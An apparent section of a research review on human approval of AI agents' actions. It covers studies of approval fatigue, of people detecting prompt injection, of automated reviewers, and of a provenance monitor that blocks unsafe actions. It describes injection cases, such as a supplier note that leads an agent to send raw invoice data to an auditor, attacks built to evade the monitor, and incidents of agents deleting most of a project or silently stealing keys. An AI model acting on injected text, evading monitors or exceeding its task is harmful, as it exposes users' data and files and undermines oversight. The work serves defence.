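Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they had less reason to monitor the agents. This may partly explain why 57% of people in Wu and colleagues' survey a year later said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

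### Reports of agents mishandling files

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gathered 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub pages where users report faults. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. The researchers labelled the first 100 by hand, then used an agent to label the full set and checked its work.

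They judged that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31, a prompt appeared but did not give the user enough information to judge the action (a few cases involved both). For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, and the prompt may show only the script's name, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

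A permission that a user grants for one task can stay in effect after that task is done. In one case, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The user was rarely the only weak point. Zhong and colleagues found that the model's behaviour contributed to 168 cases and the program around the model to 218, with many cases counted in more than one category. Prompt injection played a part in 21 cases. Most of the others involved ordinary mistakes, such as an agent deleting files when the user had asked it to archive them. Approval prompts therefore have to guard against errors as well as attacks, and a person who is used to seeing an agent make mistakes may not suspect an attacker.

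The 80 cases do not show how much riskier it is to work without prompts. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many people worked that way without trouble and how often harm occurred when people reviewed every action. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a prompt that prevented one.

Quiet attacks are especially likely to be missing. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user had noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% found out later, and 8% stayed unaware. The cases where users stayed unaware had been reported by security researchers and typically involved the silent theft of passwords or access keys.

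## Do people catch a harmful request when they are tested?

In the largest experiment so far, 13.6% of people refused a clearly dangerous command. Results from other studies range from below 10% to above 80%, largely because the researchers tested quite different things. Unlike records of everyday use, all of these studies show how often people missed the problem, because the researchers planted it.

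### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, in the same post that announced the automated reviewer as the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the normal one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

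Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused. Anthropic ran the same commands past its automated reviewer, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

These counts imply that the testers and the reviewer both stopped 137 commands and both let 110 through. Of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, the testers caught 6, about 5%. Requiring both to approve a command before it ran would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. The testers therefore rarely noticed what the reviewer overlooked, although a common argument for keeping a human in the loop is that a person will notice what a model overlooks. The 116 may, however, have included the commands whose danger was hardest to see.

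The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in agent users, but Anthropic did not report how many testers saw a dangerous command late or whether the timing was randomised. If it was not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

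Even taken at face value, the fatigue effect explains only a small part of the result. About 83% of testers approved the dangerous command when it came early, before they had much time to get tired, so shorter sessions or fewer prompts might prevent some of these approvals but probably not most of them.

### Would people do better with their own files?

The testers worked in an environment that existed only for the study. They had none of their own code to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing they approved could do harm. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, most practitioners said they granted permissions more readily in an isolated environment, so the experiment may understate how careful people are with their own projects.

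Other features of the design probably made the task easier than real life. People who know they are being tested have a reason to pay attention. The planted command was also clearly dangerous, whereas an attacker would try to make it look routine. A person would struggle to catch a harmful step that looks like normal preparation for running a project's tests, which is the case Willison worried about when he commented on the results. He doubted that any version of the automated reviewer could stop it.

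With more than a thousand testers, the average is precise to within about two percentage points. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the result can't show whether about one in seven reads every prompt and would reliably refuse such commands, or whether everyone reads an occasional prompt and one in seven happened to be reading at the right moment. A company could deal with the first situation by choosing its reviewers well, but that would not help in the second.

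Anthropic did not report how often the testers or the reviewer refused harmless commands during the experiment, so the 13.6% and the 89% show how often each stopped the dangerous command, but not how well each told dangerous commands from safe ones. People refuse about 3% of prompts in everyday use, which suggests that the testers gave the dangerous command some extra scrutiny, but the 3% comes from different people doing different work.

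It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. The post describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in a chart caption, which Willison quotes. A professional software tester may not know what a given command does. Willison accepts that constantly asking people for approval does not keep them safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the reviewer's resistance to prompt injection.

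### Do people notice that an agent has been hijacked?

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied people working with an agent that an attacker had already compromised. They recruited 303 people through Prolific and gave each three of nine tasks from everyday and professional settings such as hiring, medicine, programming, travel and email. The attack was a prompt injection in five of the tasks and worked through the agent's memory or tools in the other four. Depending on the task, the agent gave the person a distorted answer or leaked private information.

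Participants had a goal, such as choosing the best job candidate, and the tutorial encouraged them to focus on it. Each participant saw one of three warnings: a disclaimer at the start, a small reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious.

The best-known result is that 8.6% of participants perceived the attack. Li and colleagues counted anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" when a questionnaire asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, so someone briefly puzzled by an odd spelling would have qualified. When participants had to describe what was wrong, only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Roughly two thirds of those counted therefore had the wrong explanation or none.

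Both figures come from the group that saw only the opening disclaimer. The share of people who noticed something was 20.0% with the constant reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. Across all three groups, it was 14.1%. The alert stopped people's work at the suspicious output and made them acknowledge it, yet three quarters still reported nothing unusual. Li and colleagues don't say how often people reported something unusual in tasks without an attack, so some of the increase may come from warnings making people suspicious of everything.

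Li and colleagues report that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, but they also give an overall rate of 14.1%. The first figure is probably the share of people who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks, and the second the average for a single task. The paper also gives two sets of group sizes. The description of the method has three groups of about 100 people, while the results have 183 people in the disclaimer group and 60 in each of the others. Most people noticed nothing whichever figures are used, but small differences between groups are not reliable.

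In the disclaimer group, people who worked in IT and other technical jobs noticed a problem 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. They also did slightly worse with the other two warnings. In a task where the agent recommended unsafe software, none of the technical professionals in the disclaimer group noticed a problem, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but assume it was produced honestly.

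A gap of about three percentage points between groups of 69 and 114 people could easily be chance, although the explanation is plausible. Many of the tasks also had nothing to do with computing, so programmers had no special knowledge to apply. The safer conclusion is that technical experience gave people no visible protection. Participants who were more confident that they could spot AI problems did no better, noticing something 8.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for those who were less confident.

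Li and colleagues also argue that people know which tasks are risky but fail to act on it. Participants rated the attack in the medical task the most severe, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3% of the time. In the sample questionnaire, however, the severity question comes after an explanation of the attack, so the ratings measure how serious people thought the attack was once they had heard about it. They are little evidence of what people knew during the task.

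This study did not test approval prompts, since nobody asked the participants to allow or refuse an action. It resembles the part of the earlier mail example in which the assistant left the deadline notice out of its summary. In such cases no prompt appears, and the person has to find the fault in work that looks finished. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how programmers oversee agents, suggests why this is hard. In its preliminary research, participants often decided whether to check further by seeing if the result appeared to work, and they said that failures brought their attention back, but a successful injection produces no visible failure.

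### Refusing actions that nobody asked for

People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The day included 11 actions that were necessary for the task and seven that went beyond it, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Yan compared three ways of controlling the assistant.

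The 34 people who answered a prompt for every action stopped 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. They also allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they were telling the two apart. Much of what they let through was the phone call to the airport, which 30 of the 34 approved. They approved about a third of the other requests that went beyond the task. They were least willing to let the assistant announce their trip in public, which 7 approved. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

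A second group of 44 people had help from a model that looked at each action first. The model could let an action run or pass it to the person, but could not block it. It let eight actions run and passed on ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. On average, people in this group stopped 53.9% of those seven and approved the rest, which was no better than when people were prompted for every action.

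This result is some evidence against the idea that people read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them. The model cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 by removing mostly harmless ones, so seven of every ten remaining prompts concerned something the user had not asked for. People approved 46.1% of these unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% when they saw all 18 prompts. Removing prompts may not have helped because a session of 18 is too short for fatigue to matter.

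The remaining 35 people wrote rules in advance and stopped the smallest share of actions beyond the task, about 40%. They had mostly chosen "ask", so most actions still required their approval, and they approved 66.8% of the prompts for actions beyond the task. Of the 148 such actions that ran, a person had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The gap of about 20 percentage points between this group and the people who approved every action remained statistically significant after Yan's corrections, but the gap with the model-assisted group did not.

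It is unclear why people who had written rules approved more. It may be partly because those who chose "never" did not see the prompts, which left the more permissive people to answer them. That can't fully explain the result for spending, where 31 of the 35 chose "ask" and 19 of them approved the travel insurance. Even if the other four would all have refused, that is 54% of the full group, compared with 35% of the people who answered a prompt for every action and 50% of those who had the model's help. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data cannot show this, but participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, including the one that protected them least.

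People's earlier preferences were also a poor guide to what they approved. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants whether an assistant should do certain things automatically, ask first or never do them. Of the 35 who wrote rules, 17 later approved at least one action of a kind they had said it should never take. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or may not have thought much about it either time.

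Participants risked none of their own money or data. Assignment to groups was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules, though the result was similar among the 94 people who took part before then. More importantly for prompt injection, the study had no attacker, and some of the approvals may have been real consent.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

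Shops and social networks use dark patterns, page designs that push people towards choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data. These designs may also steer agents. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. Their 22 participants completed eight tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight. They supervised by watching a recording of the agent. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as an objection.

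Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided about 85% of the traps when they supervised the agent, compared with about 72% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two. The 22 participants split the tasks between them, so each task's rate is based on roughly ten people, and a few different answers could change how many tasks show an improvement.

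The improvement may be due more to the agent than to its supervisors. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it was the most resistant of the six agents they tested. On its own, it had avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised participants did worst on those five, where the agent needed their judgement, avoiding the trap only 54% of the time on average. One of the five made optional registration look compulsory, and only a quarter of supervised participants avoided it, compared with 40% of those working alone.

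Supervisors were also less aware of manipulation. They reported noticing none 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they did the task themselves. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent picked and ignored the rest of the page. When they avoided a trap, it was often because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This is a reasonable habit against prompt injection too, because it doesn't require the person to understand the attack. But it works only if the agent does something that looks surprising, and it also ends some tasks that were going well.

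### Why the results differ so much

The four studies put people in different positions:

| Study | What people were doing | How often something was wrong | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding, with prompts along the way | One prompt per session | 13.6% refused |
| Li and colleagues | Finishing a job with an agent's help | Every task | 8.6% noticed something (basic disclaimer) |
| Yan | Answering a prompt for every action | 7 of 18 prompts | 59.6% stopped |
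| Tang and colleagues | Watching a recorded agent | Every task | About 85% avoided |

The studies also differ in how rare the harmful requests were. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), Turan argues that a person who has approved hundreds of routine actions is likely to approve a malicious one too, while a person who sees only five requests will read each one. The low refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment, and its fall over the session, fit this argument. But rarity can't fully explain the results, because Li and colleagues put an attack in every task and found the lowest rate of all, and Yan's participants became no stricter when most of their prompts concerned unrequested actions.

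The task probably matters more. Yan's participants only had to decide, and the instructions told them to act as if they were supervising a new assistant, while Anthropic's testers and the people in Li and colleagues' study were trying to get something else done. One participant in Li and colleagues' study said they had noticed no risk alerts because they were concentrating on solving the problem.

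The studies also differed in how easy the problem was to see. Someone reading a prompt that offers to post publicly about a trip can see almost everything they need in order to refuse. A shell command may be just as harmful but mean nothing to someone who doesn't know the syntax, and a skewed medical report looks like any other report. None of the four studies varied only how visible the problem was, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) did, by giving 80 reviewers four versions of an approval screen.

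Stakes are a weaker explanation for the variation in results, because no participant in any of the studies had anything real to lose. They matter more when applying the results outside the studies. The practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' research said they checked more carefully when a task was important or an action could do serious damage, and less carefully when they were short of time. People protecting their own mailbox might therefore catch more harmful requests than paid testers, at least when they aren't rushed.

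A real prompt injection would usually be rare and reach the person in the middle of other work, and the attacker would try to make it look normal. The experiments by Anthropic and by Li and colleagues match those conditions much more closely than Yan's simulated day does, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to how often an approval prompt would stop an injection.

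## Why do people approve harmful requests, and does better design help?

People approve harmful requests because repetition dulls their attention, because they rely too readily on automated systems, and because prompts often leave out facts they need. These causes need different remedies. Showing fewer prompts may help people who have stopped reading, but it doesn't help those who read carefully and still lack a crucial fact. So far, the clearest gains from design have come from supplying missing facts. In an experiment with 80 people, reviewers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 24.2% with a fuller, better-organised one.

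### Habits that people bring to a prompt

Anthropic's testers refused less often as a session went on, but older research on consent dialogs suggests that people may already be in the habit of approving when a session begins.

*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People were less likely to consent when the dialog asked politely or when its buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary, although findings in social psychology suggested the opposite. Böhme and Köpsell attribute this to habit. Software constantly makes people accept licence agreements before they can continue, and the more the dialog resembled one of these, the more blindly people accepted it. To distinguish habitual responses from considered ones, the researchers looked at how long people took to answer and whether they opened the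 online help.

An agent's approval prompt resembles those dialogs too, since the work stops until the person clicks a button. So some people may approve by reflex the first time they see one. The experiment can't show how often that would be a mistake, because it measured consent to an ordinary request, with no attacker.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied a prompt meant to protect users. Before installing an app, Android users at the time saw a list of everything it would be able to access, and could only accept the whole list or cancel. The researchers surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions.

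Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could classify in person, ten had never noticed that the permission list existed. Another ten knew about it but did not look, including three who said they had stopped looking. One participant had worried about apps knowing her location, but she gradually lost her concern because so many apps asked for it. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings, so a warning was almost no help in identifying unusual apps.

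These accounts fit the idea of fatigue, but fatigue can't explain the behaviour of people who had never noticed the warnings. Attention alone wouldn't have been enough either, because only 8 of the 302 people who took a three-question quiz on what the permissions meant got every answer right. The scoring was strict, though, and about half of the individual answers were at least partly correct. Some of the errors seem to come from the wording. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as knew it let the app make calls.

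One in five interviewees could describe a specific occasion when permission warnings had led them to cancel an installation.

### How much the response to browser warnings varied

Wang and colleagues compare approval fatigue to how people treat browser security warnings, and write that users click through more than 90% of SSL warnings without reading them. An SSL warning appears when the browser cannot confirm a website's identity because someone is intercepting the connection or, often, because the owner set up the site incorrectly.

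Records of everyday browsing give a less bleak picture. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, examined more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share usage data. They measured how often people clicked through each kind of warning to the site behind it:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (a site posing as another to steal passwords) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
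| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded five of the six kinds of browser warning most of the time. Even the highest click-through rate was well below 90%. Chrome users were about twice as likely as Firefox users to click through an SSL warning. Firefox's warning showed a picture of a policeman and had the word "untrusted" in its title, and Akhawe and Felt think this contributed to the difference.

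The researchers do not attribute the whole 37-point gap between Chrome's and Firefox's click-through rates to the warnings' appearance. Chrome gave users no way to open some important sites, such as Google and PayPal, when their identity checks failed. Its figures therefore leave out warnings that people might have been especially likely to heed, which could account for up to 15 points. Firefox also saved a user's decision to trust a site, so someone who visited the same faulty site nine times might add one click-through to Firefox's figures and nine to Chrome's.

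Requiring more clicks to get past a warning seemed to have little effect on whether people did so. Chrome's warning about malicious software took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet more Chrome users dismissed it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning and that further clicks rarely change it. If the same holds for agents, a second "Are you sure?" on an approval prompt would mostly add work.

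People also rarely opened hidden details. They opened the explanation attached to Chrome's SSL warning 1.6% of the time, and nobody in the sample opened the technical details in Firefox's. A fact that could change someone's answer, such as who will receive a file, therefore needs to be in the main text of the prompt.

The records also contain signs of fatigue. The most common SSL error in Chrome made up 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through it 81.8% of the time. They clicked through warnings about expired certificates, which made up 17.6%, 57.4% of the time and took longer to decide. Akhawe and Felt see this as evidence that frequent warnings lose their effect. But an expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work, so people may have hesitated because it surprised them.

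Accuracy may also explain the differences. Nearly all the warnings about malicious software and phishing were correct, while many SSL warnings were false alarms, and in both browsers people heeded the more accurate warnings more often. Approval prompts are closer to SSL warnings, since most of the actions that trigger them are harmless. They are also usually worded as neutral questions, whereas a browser warning gives a reason to stop and recommends leaving. The low rates for malicious software therefore do not predict how people will treat approval prompts, but they show that ordinary users will abandon what they were doing when a warning is usually right and clearly describes the problem.

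An earlier laboratory experiment supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers were less careful than they would have been with their own files. In the experiment, which Akhawe and Felt cite, 80% of people clicked through an SSL warning on their bank's website. More than 40% of participants said that the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. The rate in Firefox's records was 33.0%, though the warning's wording had changed by 2013, which may explain some of the difference.

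### Relying on the agent

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike fatigue, it can affect the first prompt as much as the fiftieth. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way people work with agents encourages it, because the user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent also proposes an action before the user has formed a view, and people are more likely to agree with a suggestion they see first.

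Mitchell and colleagues connect this to an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Someone who has let an agent manage a project for months may no longer know it well enough to recognise a strange command. The argument is plausible, but it is based largely on other kinds of automation and on developers' own accounts, so we can't tell from it how many harmful approvals automation bias causes.

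Trust in the machine may also work differently for approval prompts than for browser warnings. People who trust a browser warning stay safe because the warning is advice to stop. An approval prompt usually appears because the agent is about to take an action, so people who trust the agent approve it.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of trust in people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent compared the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only three of the participants noticed. Another participant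 saw that the agent had left the official website but trusted it anyway.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a written summary linked its claims to evidence, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and any assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the checklist. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations also suggest that the design mattered, since those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

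In the last study, the researchers built the checklist into a fuller display that linked each requirement to the relevant step and screenshot. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, but the study was small and the difference could be chance. Accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. However, when people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one.

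Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. This would be a serious weakness against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent's account may be wrong about what the user most needs to check.

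Having users do more does not necessarily solve the problem. In the main study of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though they found defects much more often on some than on others. Both studies concerned finished work, and someone answering an approval prompt normally has less time and less to look at.

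### When the prompt leaves out the deciding fact

Even a careful person can approve a harmful action if nothing in the approval prompt looks wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. An instruction injected into one supplier's note causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

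The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorisation failure, in which an action acceptable by itself completes a series of steps the user has forbidden. By contrast, the user could recognise a payment to a prohibited recipient from the request alone.

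In the invoice case, the reader needs to know where the file's contents came from and what the user originally allowed. Fewer prompts, a larger warning or a more alert reader would not help.

### Four versions of an approval prompt

Hossain and colleagues tested how much that information helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each participant reviewed 12 requests from an agent working with email, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe. Some were visibly wrong, while others made sense only in light of earlier steps.

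The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. A second version added the exact details of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient. A third added the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps.

The fourth version, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the decision. It quoted the user's restriction word for word and showed the file's history beside the exact action awaiting approval. Just above the buttons was a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. The ledger highlighted the steps that supported this statement so that the reviewer could check them. It left out whether the action broke the rule, because including that would have given its users an answer that the log's users lacked.

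| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the simplest interface to the ledger, and 22.5 of those points came from adding facts. The log version added the user's instructions and the agent's history together, so the study can't separate their effects. The distinction matters to designers because a program can repeat a user's restriction in an approval prompt much more easily than it can reconstruct the history of every file.

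The benefit of organising the facts is less certain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which probably contains the true difference given their model and data, ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore have made no difference to these decisions, or even made them slightly worse. It probably saved some time, an estimated five seconds or so per decision.

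People who used the ledger also answered slightly more comprehension questions correctly (81.7%, compared with 76.7% for the log), and their confidence matched their accuracy a little more closely. So a faster display doesn't have to produce the false confidence that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found, although the difference in comprehension could be due to chance.

The ledger had no visible advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Each group of users approved 7 of 30 such requests. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better.

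However, reviewers took about twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, rated the work as much more demanding, and approved somewhat fewer legitimate requests. They still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though reviewing was their only job and, on average, half the requests were unsafe.

### Why rare requests are harder

Harmful requests are probably far rarer in everyday use than in this study. With the conventional prompt, people in the study refused 45% of harmful requests and 8.3% of legitimate ones. If 5 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, as assumed earlier, and people refuse at the same rates, they would refuse about 2 of the 5 harmful requests and 83 of the 995 legitimate ones. With the ledger, they would refuse about 4 harmful requests and 141 legitimate ones.

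Under both interfaces, only about one refusal in 38 would stop something harmful, whereas about 84% of refusals in the study were correct. The people in this example distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones as well as the study's participants did, but legitimate requests are so much more common here that even a modest rate of mistaken refusals makes them far outnumber the correct ones.

People would then learn from experience to approve. They notice a mistaken refusal because the agent stops or has to find another way to do the job, while a mistaken approval may have no visible consequence. Someone who answers 50 prompts a day would meet a harmful one about every four days, after roughly 200 legitimate requests, and might never learn that they had approved it. Reading the prompts would also take a lot of time. At the median speeds in the study, 1,000 decisions would take about four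 and a half hours with the conventional prompt and more than nine with the ledger.

The refusal rates would probably not stay the same in practice. Claude Code users refuse about 30 of every 1,000 prompts, far fewer than the 85 in the example for the conventional prompt. The comparison is rough because their work is different, but it fits the idea that people become less willing to refuse when nearly every request is legitimate. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend that future studies vary how often violations occur.

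### Choosing when to ask

If each careful decision takes half a minute, it matters when the agent asks its questions. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?*. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. People typically checked the final result, searched the agent's steps from the beginning if something looked wrong, told the agent how to fix the first mistake, and waited while it redid the work from there.

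Their model looks for the checkpoints that make this process as short as possible. Frequent checks take up time, while infrequent ones allow an early mistake to spoil everything that follows. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, for example, it will complete ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). For any possible next checkpoint, the model calculates:

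Expected time = time to check + (chance that all steps so far are right × expected time for the remaining steps) + (for each step where the first error could be, its chance × the time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish)

The program works backwards from the end of the task, finding the best next checkpoint from each possible starting point. It can use a different error rate for every step and recalculate if the agent changes its plan.

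Zhou and colleagues tested the method with 48 people from a university, who supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took 229 seconds on average when participants checked the work at points the model chose, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when participants checked only at the end. Each check also took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

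The time saved depended on where the error was. Tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, those with an error in the middle took 2% less, and those with a late error took 4.5% more. The comparison was with a single check at the end, so it does not show how the method would perform against the frequent prompts that many coding agents use.

It also concerned ordinary mistakes that people could recognise and the agent could redo. An agent cannot take back an email after a stranger has read it, so a schedule that counts only the user's time would give too little weight to errors like this. Zhou and colleagues accept this and suggest that an agent should always ask before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent usually is.

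Basing checkpoints on an agent's record has a further problem when the threat is prompt injection. Under the model, an agent needs fewer checks as it becomes more reliable, which makes sense when errors come from the agent's own limitations. But whether an agent encounters an injection depends on what it reads, so a hundred successful tasks with trustworthy documents are little evidence of how it will handle a hostile one.

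Better timing may also leave the quality of people's decisions unchanged. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to supervise agents that operate a computer. The method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than their ability to correct those actions.

### Letting code block the action

The consent ledger displays consequences worked out by a program called the monitor. In their user study, Hossain and colleagues assumed the monitor was always right. They then tested it separately, and also tried letting it block actions without an approval prompt.

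The monitor records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects, and ignores the agent's description of them. When the agent creates a file from other files, the monitor lists all of their sources as sources of the new file. This may list too many, since the new file may use only part of what the agent read, but it keeps the raw invoice rows on record even if the agent gives the file a harmless-sounding name.

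Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the action's likely effect with the user's restrictions. It classifies the action as allowed, as a violation, or as unknown if the record is incomplete. In the test, a gate blocked actions classified as violations or unknown.

The researchers tested two small open-weights models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, in 120 malicious runs each with the gate and 120 without it. Without the gate, the program approved every request. The gate reduced the number of runs with an unsafe action from 52 to 6 for Llama and from 58 to 7 for Qwen. It also stopped a few legitimate tasks, with completed runs out of 120 falling from 104 to 100 for Llama and from 110 to 106 for Qwen. Each check took about 24 milliseconds and didn't use a language model.

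These results are better than any the reviewers achieved, but the two tests are not directly comparable because the reviewers judged prepared scenarios, while the gate's figures come from complete runs by weak models. The comparison with automatic approval also shows only how much the gate improves on having no review, not how it would perform against a person, and nobody in the experiment worked alongside the gate.

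In a separate test, the monitor worked best when it had both the task history and the user's restrictions. It flagged 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 without its memory of the task so far. When it had the history but could only warn about sensitive actions in general, because it lacked the user's restrictions, it flagged 30 and raised three times as many false alarms.

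The monitor was weaker against attacks designed with the defence in mind, flagging 60 of the 80 violations and allowing 12 unsafe runs with Llama instead of 6. The researchers finalised those attacks before the test, so an attacker who could keep adjusting them might do better. The gate also needs a complete record of the agent's actions, which many real tools may not provide. When part of the record was missing, blocking every unknown case reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing such cases to a person and stating clearly what evidence is missing, so that people spend their attention on decisions the code can't settle.

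## Can an automated reviewer take the person's place?

An automated reviewer can take over most routine approvals, and in tests it has stopped far more harmful actions than people did. It still misses some, especially when the user hasn't said what the agent may touch. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, whose reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, while the testers refused 13.6%.

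### How auto mode reaches a decision

Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent lists the branches on the team's server and proposes to delete several. Anthropic adapted this example from its incident log.

Ordinary code checks the proposed action first. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user's permission rules apply, but auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one covering every Python script. Those would let the riskiest commands skip review. Actions that only read, and most edits inside the project folder, then run without review. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites, goes to the reviewer.

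By default, the reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5. In the design Anthropic published in March, the reviewer first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, leaning towards blocking. If it chooses to block, it then reasons through the action before making a final decision. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, while the full process blocked 0.4%.

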